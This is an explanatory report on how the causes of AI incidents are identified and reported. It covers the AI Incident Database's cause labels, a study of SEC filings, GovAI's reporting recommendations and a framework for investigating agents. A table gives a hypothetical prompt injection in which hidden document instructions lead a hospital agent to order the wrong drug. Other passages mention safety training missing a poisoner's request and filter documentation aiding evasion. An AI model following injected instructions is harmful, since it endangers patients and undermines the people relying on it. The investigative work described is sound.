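| Generalization failure | 68 | 24 |
| Unsafe exposure or access | 47 | 15 or fewer |
| Lack of transparency | 42 | 15 or fewer |
| Distributional bias | 39 | 25 |
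| Misinformation generation hazard | 36 | 15 or fewer |
| Limited dataset | 36 or fewer | 26 |
| Incomplete data attribute capture | 36 or fewer | 20 |
| Underfitting | 36 or fewer | 15 |

The high counts for "known" failures are surprising, because Pittaras and McGregor write that outsiders seldom know the exact causes. The counts may be high partly because some labels describe what anyone can see. For example, a false news story written by a chatbot is enough to show a misinformation hazard, but it doesn't show why the chatbot wrote it.

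None of the eight labels refers specifically to a filter, safety training or serving software. The most common one, generalization failure, normally means that a system does badly on inputs unlike its training examples. It could cover both a skill gap, such as an assistant getting an unusual newborn's dose wrong, and safety training that doesn't carry over to a poisoner's unusually worded request. The counts are also weak evidence about language models, since autonomous driving (37 incidents) and face recognition (24) are more common among the known goals than chatbots (18).

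*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses disagreement between annotators using the database's scheme for classifying harms, which covers 214 incidents. Better definitions and examples reduced the disagreement but didn't remove it, partly because annotators bring different cultural and personal experience. The paper gives no figure for how often coders agree on causes, which the database classifies under a separate scheme. Agreement on causes is probably no better, because a harm is usually easier to observe than the technical fault behind it.

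### Why press reports seldom support a technical cause

Paeth and colleagues, who work on the database, explain that it relies mainly on news stories, legal allegations and other public disclosures. These rarely include the model's exact version or configuration. If the hospital's assistant gave a wrong dose, a reporter could describe the dose and the injury accurately, but readers could not tell from the story whether the cause was a skill gap, a serving defect or a question rerouted to a weaker model.

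Repeated incidents don't necessarily make causes easier to identify. For example, several crashes may involve the same model of self-driving car, but if the reports contain no technical details, nobody can tell whether the crashes share a cause. Journalists may also merge separate events into one story, which removes the details that would distinguish them.

Developers know more than reporters, but sometimes still too little to establish what caused an incident. Customers can alter a system or connect it to other software, and logs can be incomplete, corrupted or deliberately destroyed. Deciding whether the AI caused the harm also requires judging what would have happened without it. Paeth and colleagues therefore expect some facts to stay unknown even if reporting becomes mandatory. They add that aviation and cybersecurity keep useful incident records despite uncertainty.

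In some incidents, no technical component failed. For example, someone who makes a deepfake of a politician may be using software that works as its maker intended. This affects how to interpret studies that count causes across many incidents. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) analysed 499 publicly reported incidents and attributed most of them to problems with how people used the systems. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) examined 202 privacy and ethics incidents and found that developers and users report too little.

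The first result does not show that safety layers rarely fail. If the poisoner gets an answer from the hospital's assistant, a coder could reasonably call the cause misuse, and a count of use-related causes would not show that the model also complied and the filter also passed the draft. A scheme on the AI Incident Database that codes whether a risk arises before or after deployment has a similar limit. It cannot separate gaps in skill from gaps in safety training, because both arise before deployment.

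*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) calls incident analysis in AI safety "nascent" and describes one method in which language models infer candidate causes from existing incident reports. These causes go into a fault tree, a diagram of the events that could combine to produce a failure. An investigator could use the tree to decide what to ask the developer, but it can't supply a filter score that the reporter never saw.

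### What companies tell their investors

Companies with shares traded in the United States must file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) checked whether publicly known AI incidents appear in those reports.

The study started with 1,389 incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated 2019 to 2026, and could match 307 to 21 publicly traded US companies. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft account for more than three-quarters of the matches. For each matched incident, the study searched the company's annual, quarterly and current reports from the following 12 months and recorded the most specific disclosure.

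| Most specific disclosure found | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a related lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only general language about that kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

A recheck moved one incident from the second row to the first, which would bring the first row's total to five. In 194 of the 278 cases, the general language was only loosely relevant, matching either the technology or the harm but not both.

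Careless searching probably doesn't explain the low count. Chincholikar and Chawla took 40 incidents that seemed to have no specific disclosure, read every relevant filing in full, and found no disclosures they had missed. With only 40 incidents checked, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 7%.

The result doesn't show that companies broke the law, because they have to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and many incidents may not meet that standard. The few specific disclosures were mostly about incidents with legal consequences or large costs, such as roughly $304 million at the property company Zillow and $478 million at General Motors' self-driving unit, Cruise.

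The study also doesn't measure how often companies know or explain the cause of a failure. Its categories record whether a filing identifies an incident, and a filing can do that by reporting a loss without mentioning what went wrong in the software. The study does imply that investors could learn the cause of very few of these incidents from the filings alone. A company might still publish a detailed explanation elsewhere, but Chincholikar and Chawla didn't search company blogs. An account like Anthropic's post-mortem of its serving defects would have counted only if the company had repeated it in a filing.

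The sample also excludes 243 incidents that involved private companies and 400 in which the organisation couldn't be identified with enough confidence. A second coder checked 80 of the matched incidents, chosen to include many hard cases, and agreed on the company 82.5% of the time. Deciding whether the company's model or its filter was at fault would be harder than identifying the company.

### What reporting rules ask for

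Governments can demand information that companies don't volunteer. The EU AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents to national authorities. The EU also has a code of practice for general-purpose models, and California has a law, SB 53, for the most advanced models. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, argues that such rules don't reliably lead to reports, independent investigations or shared lessons.

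It uses the Hugging Face breach as a test. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation or require developers to routinely share lessons with the rest of the industry. California officials said the breach fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting, so an incident that led to published reports by OpenAI and METR could have produced no report to the state.

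Rules that don't require an outside investigation may still require the developer to do its own root-cause analysis. GovAI's summary of the brief covers only outside investigations. The wording of the Act, the code and SB 53 determines whether a company must explain the cause in its own report and how long it must keep the evidence.

GovAI makes seven recommendations, and several would directly affect whether anyone can establish a cause.

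| Subject | What GovAI recommends |
|---|---|
| Which events count | Include near misses, and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use |
| Who investigates | Independent investigators, for sufficiently serious cases |
| What evidence survives | Rules that specify the data developers must preserve |
| Who acted | More reliable ways to trace an agent to its operator |
| Willingness to report | Trial legal protections for companies that report early and candidly |
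| What happens next | Plans to fix the failure, checks that the fixes happen, and lessons shared across the industry |

Near misses matter for diagnosis because a reporting rule that covers only actual harm would exclude the harmful drafts that a filter blocks. In the earlier worked example, the filter blocked 90% of harmful drafts. Reporting each blocked draft would be impractical, but a developer could report changes in how often the filter blocks them.

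*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes near misses in its working definition of an incident but notes that no consensus on a definition had emerged by July 2025. The idea of independent investigation predates the Hugging Face breach. In 2024, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that an investigative safety board could analyse the root causes of significant incidents.

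### The data needed to investigate an agent

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose a more specific list of evidence. They argue that existing reporting processes rely too much on public data, which leaves out an agent's written reasoning and browser history. Chan works at GovAI, so the two similar proposals aren't entirely independent.

Their framework divides the possible causes into three kinds of factor. Suppose the hospital's agent orders the wrong drug for a patient.

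| Factor | Possible cause of the wrong order | Evidence that could help |
|---|---|---|
| System | The model's training data had little about the drug | Documentation of the system, and access to test it |
| Contextual | A document contained hidden instructions that the agent followed (a prompt injection) | The activity log, including the text the agent received |
| Cognitive | The agent misunderstood the nurse's request | The activity log, including the agent's reasoning |

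Ezell and colleagues also ask for information about the agent's tools. Without it, an error caused by a drug database returning the wrong entry could look like a misunderstanding by the agent.

These factors don't separate capability failures from safety failures. For example, weak safety training and missing medical knowledge are both system factors, and an agent that fails to see a danger could have a cognitive problem that began in training. An investigator could still use the evidence on the list to separate many of these causes, as long as the activity log includes the drafts and filter scores.

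### What developers object to

Much of this evidence is sensitive. An agent's browser history can reveal private information about its user, and documentation of a filter can help someone evade it. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, wasn't responding to GovAI or to Ezell and colleagues, but its concerns apply here. It expects companies to become less open if what they reveal could lead to penalties or lawsuits or help a competitor. It also thinks companies should share most near misses voluntarily, because a broad legal duty might discourage them from raising early warnings.

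The concern about penalties partly supports GovAI's proposed legal protections. The disagreement over near misses is harder to resolve. Developers may well give franker accounts in a voluntary exchange, but those taking part would decide what outsiders learn.

The Forum also objects to short deadlines that require a company to have found the cause, since the company would have to guess or take staff off the repair. Anthropic was slow to find its serving defects, which supports this objection. A regulator could ask for a brief notice first and an explanation of the cause later.

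However, preserving the evidence can't wait for the later report. If the hospital deleted the full text of most requests after two weeks, an investigator who arrived after a month would probably find the draft behind the wrong dose gone.
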